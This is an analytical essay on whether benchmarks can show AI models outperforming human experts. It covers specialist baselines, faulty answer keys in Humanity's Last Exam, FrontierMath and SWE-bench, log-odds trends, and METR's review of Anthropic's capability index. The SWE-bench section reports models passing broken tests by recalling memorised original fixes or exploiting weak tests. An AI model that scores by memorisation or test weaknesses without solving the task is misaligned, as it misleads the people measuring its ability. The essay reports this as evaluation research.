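Suppose an exam covers physics, chemistry and biology equally. Each of three specialists scores 80% in their own science and 34% in the other two, roughly the GPQA figures for specialists and non-specialists. A model scores 75% in all three sciences.

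| | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 80% | 34% | 34% | 49% |
| Chemist | 34% | 80% | 34% | 49% |
| Biologist | 34% | 34% | 80% | 49% |
| Model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Relevant specialist for each question | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model outscores every individual by 26 points on the whole exam, which makes it superhuman in Cunningham's strong sense, even though it trails the relevant specialist in every subject. It is also superhuman in the medium sense if the group combines its answers by a plain vote. If the three specialists make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options, and ties are broken at random, their vote would be right about 57% of the time, because the two non-specialists on each question often outvote the specialist.

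The model falls short in the super-strong sense. The chance that at least one of the three people answers a given question correctly is 1 − 0.2 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 91%. That figure includes lucky guesses, so the fairer target is the 80% you get by choosing the person by field before seeing the answers. The model misses both targets, so its lead over every individual is compatible with the ceiling.

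GPQA's design mostly avoids this problem because its specialists answered questions only in their own field, but some of the problem remains within each field. The NYU post points out that even experts in the same subfield can have non-overlapping knowledge, and an astrophysicist may be little better than a chemist at a question about quantum computing. A person who works on the exact topic of a question might do as well as Astra, and the question's writer presumably would, since the writer's answer is the one used for grading.

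ChemBench, an exam of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, is more exposed to it. R&D World, a trade publication, repeats Stanford HAI's finding that models on average outperform chemists on the exam. The comparison used 19 chemists with different specialities, who volunteered to answer a subset of 236 questions and could use tools such as web search on some of them. In the 2025 study by Adrian Mirza and colleagues that introduced the exam, OpenAI's o1-preview scored almost twice as high as the best chemist.

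The questions range from organic synthesis to toxicology, so much of the exam was outside each volunteer's speciality. In the three-science example, breadth alone gives the model a score about one and a half times any specialist's, so breadth could explain a good part of the ChemBench result. Comparing each chemist with the model only on questions in that chemist's own area would show how much breadth matters, but with 19 people and 236 questions, there would be very few answers to compare in each area.

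### An apparent plateau at the best human score

MMMU is an exam of about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects. The questions combine text with images such as charts and diagrams. In February 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 88.2%, according to Stanford HAI, compared with 88.6% for the best human expert. Three other models scored within two points of Gemini. These scores seem to match what the ceiling argument predicts.

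The "experts" were 90 college seniors. Xiang Yue and colleagues, who published the exam in 2023, recruited three for each subject and gave all three the same 30 questions. The students could consult textbooks but not the internet. The 88.6% figure combines the scores of the best student in each subject, as nobody took the whole exam. The middle students averaged 82.6% and the lowest 76.2%.

Luck could produce most of that spread. With 30 questions and a true ability of 82.6%, the standard deviation of a student's score is

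√(0.826 × 0.174 / 30) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

The best of three equally able students would, on average, score about 0.85 standard deviations above their shared ability, or roughly 88.5%, and the worst would score about 76.7%. Both are very close to the reported figures. The calculation treats all the questions as equally hard, and luck would explain somewhat less of the spread if their difficulty varied. Even so, 88.6% probably overstates what a good student in each subject can do.

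Gemini's score therefore puts it above the typical senior in their own subject. This is a stronger result than beating generalists, because the model's breadth gives it no advantage here. But the students were years from being leading experts, so the near tie can't mark the limit of what a model can learn from expert writing. The same model would have looked clearly superhuman if Stanford HAI had used the median student as the human baseline.

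### What short closed questions leave out

The test questions may have been in the models' training data. GPQA has been public since 2023, and Vals AI's page reprints several sample questions with worked answers. A model that had memorised the answers would score well even if it couldn't solve the problems, whereas the people in the baseline were seeing the questions for the first time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, OpenAI published 160 questions from FrontierScience, a newer test in the same three sciences, and held others back to check for this. If a model did much better on the published questions than on equally hard hidden ones, the published ones were probably in its training data.

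Multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such exams, found "convergence cues" throughout TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. A question has a convergence cue when the right option shares the most features with the others, so a test-taker can spot it without knowing the subject.

Even a sound exam tests only a small part of a scientist's job. GPQA budgeted half an hour for writing each question and lists the right answer among three wrong ones. A researcher has to decide what to ask, find the relevant evidence and notice when something has gone wrong.

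FrontierScience includes olympiad questions, which each have a single checkable answer, and research tasks, which should take at least three to five hours and are marked on a ten-point scheme. GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. The gap is partly because the research tasks are harder, and GPT-5, which marked them, may have marked some badly. The Decoder gives no human score for FrontierScience. On PaperArena, a test of research agents, Stanford HAI reports that the best agent scored 38.8%, against 83.5% for PhD experts.

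Both results are from older models, and scores on research tasks have since risen quickly. Terminal-Bench-Science contains 70 research workflows that specialists wrote and reviewed. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 22.4% on these workflows, and its successor, Astra, scores 64.6%. Their GPQA scores are 94.6% and 96.0%, so GPQA alone would show almost no progress.

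## Whether tests written by experts can show better-than-expert results

An exam like GPQA grades each answer against one written by an expert. If the expert's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. The lead over experts that an exam can show therefore depends on how often its answer key is wrong and whether anyone can find and correct the mistakes.

### How wrong keys shrink a lead

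Suppose the answer key to a 1,000-question exam is wrong on 80 questions. An expert correctly answers 90% of the 920 questions with correct keys. On the other 80, the expert makes the same mistake as the question writer half the time and gives the true answer the other half. An imaginary perfect test-taker always gives the true answer.

| | True answers | Marks under the key |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 828 + 40 = 868 | 828 + 40 = 868 |
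| Perfect answerer | 920 + 80 = 1,000 | 920 + 0 = 920 |

The expert loses 40 marks for correct answers where the answer key is wrong and gains 40 for repeating the key's mistakes, so the expert's score of 86.8% happens to equal their true accuracy. Someone who answers every question correctly scores only 92% because of the errors in the key. The test therefore shows a gap of 5.2 percentage points between the two, when the true gap is 13.2.

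More generally, let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the expert's accuracy on the sound questions and c the share of wrong keys that the expert repeats. If the expert otherwise answers the faulty questions correctly, then

true gap = (1 − e)(1 − a) + ec

measured gap = (1 − e)(1 − a) − ec

When the expert makes the same mistake as the answer key, the expert gains a mark and the perfect answerer loses one, so the gap between their scores narrows by two marks. This expert and the perfect answerer get the same score when the key is wrong on one question in six. If the key is wrong more often than that, the expert scores higher.

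A model can score above 92% on this exam only by reproducing wrong answers, at least 40 of them if it gets 96%.

### When human opinion is the right answer

Examiners can correct a wrong answer key only if the question has an answer that doesn't depend on what people think. Cunningham points out that some tasks have no such answer. With rare exceptions, a sentence means what the average reader takes it to mean. In content moderation, where a company decides which posts break its rules, the standard is usually a majority vote of paid raters or the considered judgment of a senior employee, so a model can at best match that standard.

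Models can still beat the human baseline on tests of this kind. Suppose a single rater agrees with the majority on 85% of posts, and a model trained on thousands of past votes agrees on 95%. The model is better than one rater at predicting the majority, but the test can't show whether it judges posts better than the majority does. Cunningham suggests that results like this may occur because the model is more consistent than individual people, or because the baseline comes from amateurs while the answer key comes from experts.

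In 2023 Simone Tedeschi and colleagues examined early claims of superhuman language understanding based on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two popular tests of language understanding and reading comprehension. They argued that serious flaws in the tests undermined the comparison between people and models. Cunningham cites them for the point that the people who make these tests typically write the labels, which makes a superhuman result impossible to observe. The models they discussed are obsolete, but the objection about labels applies however good the model is.

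The correct answers to most science questions don't depend on what experts believe. An expert wrote the key to GPQA's question about mitochondrial proteins, but the gene's location would be the same even if every biologist were wrong about it. If a model disagrees with the key and the evidence supports the model's answer, the examiners can change the key.

Many professional exams fall in between. Which treatment helps patients most is a factual question, but a medical exam's answer key may record a guideline committee's opinion on it. A model that answered with a better treatment would be marked wrong until the committee changed its recommendation.

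### Why experts can set questions they couldn't answer

Experts can write questions that other experts can't answer, because the writer doesn't have to find the answer the way a test-taker does.

One method is to start from the answer, as with the list of multiplied primes, where the writer multiplies and the test-taker has to factor. Writers may also have information that test-takers lack. A question in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used test for frontier models, asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Someone who has dissected the bird can count them, while others have to remember a description or work it out from general anatomy. A mathematician can also spend two years proving a result and then turn it into a question that others have an afternoon to answer.

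A panel of experts can write an exam that none of them could pass without preparation. If a model passed it unaided, and the experts failed even the questions in their own fields under the same conditions, that would be a better-than-expert result. But it wouldn't show that the model could create new knowledge, because someone already knew each answer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a test of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

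Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these led to questions that went to human reviewers. Each review took an estimated three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five.

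Because of this selection, the launch scores are a poor measure of the gap between models and people. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, but Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design. The organisers filtered out questions that models could answer, but not questions that experts could answer. If they had done the reverse, the same models might have looked superhuman.

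Keeping only questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors draft 10,000 questions, and 500 of them have wrong keys. If models answer 80% of the 9,500 sound questions correctly, the other 1,900 stay in the test. Nearly all the faulty questions stay too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

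FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

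The organisers arrived at lower figures. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and repeated the exercise with another 200. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) estimate in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*, that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public exam's answers. For a subset of questions on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

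They also defend some of the disputed answers. Certain questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't confirm by searching the literature. That is a fair reply to an audit based on published papers. But if a contributor's unpublished result conflicts with the literature, a model that follows the literature loses the mark, and nobody can tell whether its answer was wrong.

The most thorough audit so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models. It covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, several models made eight attempts at it, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts settled on revised versions of 1,143. They classified the other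 689 as uncertain.

Many of the revisions changed only an answer's explanation, which is not used in scoring. The last two columns below cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
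| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Grok gained about 9 points on the whole exam and 35 on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up roughly 26% of the exam. The other models in the table give almost the same figure. Grok therefore answered only about 24% of the remaining questions correctly, against 43% of the changed ones after correction. This is what we would expect if the selection process let in easy questions with wrong keys. Questions were included only if the models of 2024 failed them, and a model could fail an easy question if its key was wrong.

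Another possible explanation is that the corrected keys lean towards answers that models tend to give, because the auditors consulted models' answers while checking and repairing questions. The auditors say that experts made the final decisions, but we can't tell from these scores how much the models' answers influenced those experts.

Even the highest of these scores, from February 2026, was well below the limit set by wrong answers in the key. With those errors, a model that answered every question correctly would score perhaps 75% to 85%, depending on the audit. The errors lowered models' scores by 8 to 10 points in most cases, but they weren't the main reason models missed questions. Stronger models have come out since, and the organisers plan a regularly updated edition, HLE-Rolling, for when scores approach the limit.

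The 689 uncertain questions are a bigger obstacle to showing a better-than-expert result. The auditors concentrated their repairs on mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computer science, where they could settle disputes reliably, and were more cautious elsewhere. In the humanities, a model's answer that is better than the contributor's may be indistinguishable from a wrong one.

### FrontierMath

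Mathematicians can settle such disputes by argument, which makes mathematics the best case for an expert-written exam. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run code before it submits an answer, which is usually a number or a formula. Only this answer counts, so a model can get a problem right without having a proof.

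In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, after human review, the edition released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, the reviewers corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

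If each of those 19 errors had put a wrong answer in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4. The scores of improving models would have levelled off there, and readers could easily have mistaken that plateau for a limit on what models can learn from human mathematics.

Scores on the corrected problems showed no such plateau. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected set by June 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem still unsolved by AI, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

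The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different editions of FrontierMath, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had counted against the launch model, it would have solved only about 8% of the sound ones. A more serious concern is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Anthropic has no such access, though, and its Fable 5 scored 88%, which already covers most of the rise.

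Probably no single mathematician could match Astra across all of Tier 4's branches. It is less clear whether a specialist in the relevant branch could match it on each problem, because the specialists who wrote the problems already knew the answers. To find out, Epoch AI would have to give another researcher in the same branch several days to work on each problem.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems, but a review with AI assistance found errors in a large share of them. Mathematicians could confirm an error once someone had pointed it out, so the corrected exam could give credit for an answer better than the problem author's.

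### Programming tests that reject working code

Programming benchmarks use a program to check answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code and writes a fix. Software then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular human fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works just as well.

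The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix fails if the programmer chose another name.

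By this count, about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. If nobody could pass those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, three points above the record. We should expect progress on such a test to slow near 80% regardless of the models' ability.

A model can exceed the fair maximum if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of some human fixes.

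OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

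A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some had tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. Others may have had hidden requirements that the model guessed or remembered. Errors in the test therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and we can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

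This is a reason to be cautious about any correction that starts from the questions models get wrong. OpenAI's first audit started there, so it could only find faults that were likely to be lowering models' scores. If examiners remove those questions and leave the ones that models pass too easily, the corrected score will be too high. OpenAI also sells coding models, and benefits if people blame the test for slow progress. But it has published several of the faulty tasks, so other programmers can judge them.

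### Checks that don't rely on an expert's answer

Some ways of testing a model don't need an expert's answer key. Each can in principle show a better-than-expert result but has its own weakness.

| Method | What decides the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Software checks every step | Someone must make sure that the formal statement means what they intended |
| Unsolved problem | A proof, or a solution that people can check | Nobody knows in advance how hard the problem is |
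| Real outcome | What happens in the world | Results can be slow to arrive, and luck affects them |
| Blind preference | Judges who don't know who produced the work | Judges may not recognise work that is better than their own |

A machine can confirm that a formal proof is correct even if every mathematician expected the theorem to be false. This kind of checking works for mathematics and for some questions about software, but a historian's argument can't be reduced to steps that a machine can check.

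If a model solves a problem that really was unsolved, it has done something no person had done, and it can't have copied the answer from its training data. People might still have been able to solve the problem, since many problems remain open because few people have tried them. Failure is even weaker evidence of what the model can do, because the problem may be impossible to solve.

Tests scored against real outcomes can show better-than-expert results in subjects where nobody can write a proof. An expert and a model can forecast the same hundred events, and neither forecast affects the outcomes. The comparison needs many events, because one lucky guess can make a poor forecaster look good. It also works only for questions that events eventually settle, which excludes most questions about how well a legal opinion is written.

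Lawyers can compare legal opinions without knowing who wrote them, and they may well prefer one they couldn't have written themselves. But if they consistently choose a model's opinions over their colleagues', that shows only that they like the model's opinions better, which may or may not mean those opinions are legally sounder.

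## Whether progress slows at the human level

If the ceiling argument is right and human data limits models to the level of good human work, scores should rise while models still have better human answers to learn from, then flatten at the human baseline. Scores over several years test this prediction more directly than any single score.

If human performance limits language models, their scores should level off near the human baseline, wherever that falls on a test's scale. People guessed 29% of tokens correctly in the 2022 experiment, and the specialists OpenAI recruited scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, so models should plateau near 30% on the first task and near 70% on the second. If scores on every test flatten only as they approach 100%, the likelier cause is that they can't go any higher than 100%.

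### Why percentages flatten on their own

Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly double every year, starting at 1 to 1. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so odds of 4 to 1 mean a score of 80%.

| Year | Odds | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | | 0 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 13 | 2 |
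| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 3 | 5 |

If experts score 90% on this test, the model gains 39 points in the three years it takes to match them, then only 8 in the next two. On a chart, progress would appear to slow at the human level, although the model's underlying rate of improvement never changed. If the experts had scored 60%, the same model would have passed them in the first year with no sign of a ceiling there.

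The last column removes this illusion by converting each score p to log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), which rise by exactly 1 each time the odds double. On this scale, a steady trend is a straight line, so a real slowdown appears as a bend.

Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, made this mistake and then corrected it. The essay originally claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing down. Measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate, though, results in the ImageNet competition, where programs name the objects in photographs, improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. (Near the top of the scale, this measure behaves almost exactly like log-odds.)

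Log-odds are also misleading if a perfect score isn't attainable, as GPQA shows. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 39%. OpenAI's o3, announced 21 months later, scored 87.7%, and GPT-6 Astra, which followed after another 21 months, scored 96.0%.

| | GPT-4 to o3 | o3 to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 48.7 | 8.3 |
| Doublings of the odds, if every key is right | 3.5 | 1.8 |
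| Doublings of the odds, if 6 of the 198 keys are wrong | 3.8 | 3.3 |

In the second row, the pace of improvement halves just after models pass the specialists, as we would expect if there were a ceiling near the human level. But one audit of GPQA flagged six questions whose answer keys might be wrong. If six keys are wrong and every model lost those marks, scores should be calculated from the other 192 questions. The third row does this, and most of the slowdown disappears. Because the trend depends on only six questions, it is poor evidence for or against a ceiling.

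### Older tests, and how long machines took to cross the human range

*Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) charts progress on six well-known tests, including handwritten digits, speech recognition, ImageNet and reading comprehension. It rescales the scores on each test linearly so that the first recorded score is −1 and the human score is 0. On this chart, models took about 18 years to pass the human score on MNIST, the digits test, about six on ImageNet and only about one on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018.

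The lines cross zero, the human score, without levelling off, which is evidence against a general barrier there. But most of them end soon afterwards, because researchers move on to a harder test once models have passed the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the two tests aren't comparable, so nobody can combine them into a long trend. This kind of chart can show that models reached the human score, but not much about how fast they improved beyond it.

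Passing the human score on a benchmark could also mean very little. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018, language models were beating the human score on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

The research group AI Impacts studied how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30, ending in 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that machines needed over 14 years to match an untrained person at classifying photographs, and then only three more to match a trained one.

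| | Time to cross the human range | Further progress after that, up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years | about 11 years |
| Go | more than 30 years | 3 years |
| ImageNet | 3 years | 5 years |

Chess has the best scale of the three. Elo ratings have no maximum, and they are a form of log-odds, since a 400-point lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. Programs took 49 years to cross that range, gaining an average of about 42 points a year, which is a 28% annual improvement in the odds. They continued to improve for more than a decade after passing the world's best players.

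Chess and Go programs get most of their strength from search, and the best Go programs also rely on self-play, so their records can't show what happens to a system that learns only from people. ImageNet is a closer comparison because the networks learned from labels supplied by people. They kept improving for five years after reaching the level of a trained person. However, ImageNet's makers had several people check each picture, so a network that beat one person may only have moved closer to the group's consensus, which would be Cunningham's noise mechanism.

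### ARC-AGI-2 and the choice of human baseline

ARC-AGI-2 is a puzzle test that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Members of the public averaged 60% when the foundation tested them, and each task was solved by at least two people.

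The best model score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% by July 2026. The odds of solving a task went from about 1:32 to more than 12:1, doubling 8.6 times in 14 months. Reaching the average person's 60% took 5.6 of those doublings, and the other three came afterwards.

This is a better test than GPQA of whether progress slows at the human level, because the average test-taker's score of 60% is near the middle of the scale, where percentages distort progress very little. If models had stalled at that level, their scores would have stayed around 60%, with plenty of unsolved tasks left to measure any further gains.

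Whether the best model is "superhuman" depends on the human baseline. The model beats the average test-taker by more than 30 points but falls short of a panel that gets credit for every task at least two of its members solved. The foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, so the panel scores 100% and no model could beat it.

A perfect panel score also doesn't require any very good panellists. Suppose ten people attempt each task, and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

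1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 99.8%

so almost every task would pass the check even if nobody in the group could do better than 60% overall. Cunningham's strong sense of superhuman calls for the score of the best single person, and neither 60% nor 100% is that.

The test-takers weren't experts either, so the 60% line represents ordinary human ability at puzzles. Each puzzle also has one exact answer, so developers can easily generate similar puzzles, train models on them and check the answers automatically. ARC-AGI-2 is therefore strong evidence that current systems don't stall at the level of the average person, but it doesn't show whether models trained to imitate experts would stall at expert level.

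### A scale that joins many tests

Researchers can keep measuring progress after a test saturates if some models have taken both that test and a harder one. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90%. On a harder test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. B's odds of a correct answer on the easy test are nine times A's, and C's odds on the hard test are nine times B's. If both tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, C's odds would be 81 times A's on either test, even though A and C have no test in common.

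The Epoch Capabilities Index does this on a large scale. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Epoch AI gives each model m a single capability C, and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply the test separates models. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. This puts capability on a log-odds scale with no upper limit. Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

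Epoch AI gives the best model's index score as about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The score therefore rose by about 16 points in the first 21 months and 25 in the next 21, while progress on GPQA appeared to halve from the first period to the second. A fault in GPQA, or the end of its scale, therefore explains the apparent slowdown better than a limit in the models does. Epoch AI puts the recent rate at 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the edition, and dates the faster trend to the spring of 2024.

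Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress. On three of them, separate trends for ordinary models and reasoning models fit the data best. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

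Epoch AI acknowledges that several things changed in the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning and let models do more computing for each answer. So the faster trend began at about the time developers started relying less on imitation, and it can't show how far imitation alone would have taken the models.

The index also has no human baseline, because nobody has given all 37 tests to a group of people. A single score would also describe a person badly, since a chemist who does well on the chemistry questions may do badly on the mathematics. Models have passed human baselines in different subjects at different times. If each subject had its own ceiling, the index would slow gradually as models reached one after another, rather than sharply at a particular score, but it has not slowed so far.

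Still, an index can only include tasks that somebody has turned into a test, and Epoch AI has to add harder tests as models exhaust the old ones. If people mostly write tests with answers that a program can check, the index will keep rising even if models have stopped improving at everything else. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that this selection makes benchmark trends much steeper than progress on real work.

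### METR's report on Anthropic

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index for its models, including unreleased ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined these scores between August and October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November.

The central result, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered interviews and data about training, and judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

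METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's staff using AI in their research, mostly as an assistant.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Indian Express reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too.

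Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the main objections. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in scores. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's speed-up is also smaller when measured against rival companies' models, which may mean Anthropic was partly catching up. METR itself warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

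These objections matter a great deal for forecasting when AI will start to improve itself, but less for whether progress slows at the human level. A ceiling would make progress slower than before, and even Ord's reading and the bottom of METR's range are above the earlier rate. METR tried different statistical methods, dropped some benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave a figure near two.

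METR also looked for shortages that might stop progress within the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, computing power or data. This is the closest thing to an inside check on whether human data is running out, but METR said it wasn't confident in the assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted this analysis as well.

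As with Epoch AI's index, these scores cover tasks that are easy to grade, and the scale includes no human group. The scores may also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR noted that mathematics scores weren't rising much faster than before, even though models were by then solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Scores on a mathematics test have little room to rise once models solve nearly all of it.

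### Limits that depend on computing power

Some scores do stop rising, at least for models of a given size. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a model can score after all its later training, given the amount of computing used to pretrain it. They studied about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and evaluated about 2,400 more, nearly all with weights that anyone can download.

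For each of six tests, they drew a line that 98% of models fall on or below at each level of computing. They used the 98th percentile instead of the record so that a few freak results wouldn't move the line. If z is the logarithm of the computing used, the line has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

It starts near y₀, rises as computing increases and levels off at y₀ + L, which may be well short of 100%.

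They then fitted the line to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If nothing had changed, about 98% of the newer models would again fall below it. This held to within two percentage points on GPQA, the reasoning tests BBH and MuSR, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. On the hardest level of MATH, a competition mathematics test, more of the newer models scored above the line than expected. The same happened to a smaller degree on a test of following instructions.

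Even fairly small models improved much more in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. For models with 13 billion weights, the estimated attainable score in mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

The stable limits on four of the six tests don't show a ceiling at the human level, because each limit applies to one level of computing, which is unrelated to human performance. With 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, the attainable score on GPQA was 42%, far below the 65% that specialists scored on the full set of questions. A developer with more computing could expect a higher score. BLOOM's trouble with rare facts is similar, since a bigger model has more room to store what it reads, and that problem is different from a shortage of good writing to learn from.

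The way the leaderboard runs its tests may explain part of the pattern. On the four stable tests, its software checks which of the listed options the model assigns the highest probability, so the model can't work through the question first. On the mathematics and instruction tests, where the limit moved, the model writes out a full answer and could use what it had learned from reinforcement learning about reasoning at length. Zhang and colleagues attribute the split to the difference between knowledge and reasoning. They may well be right, but they would need to let the models reason on all six tests to find out.

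## Studies against professionals, graded by professionals

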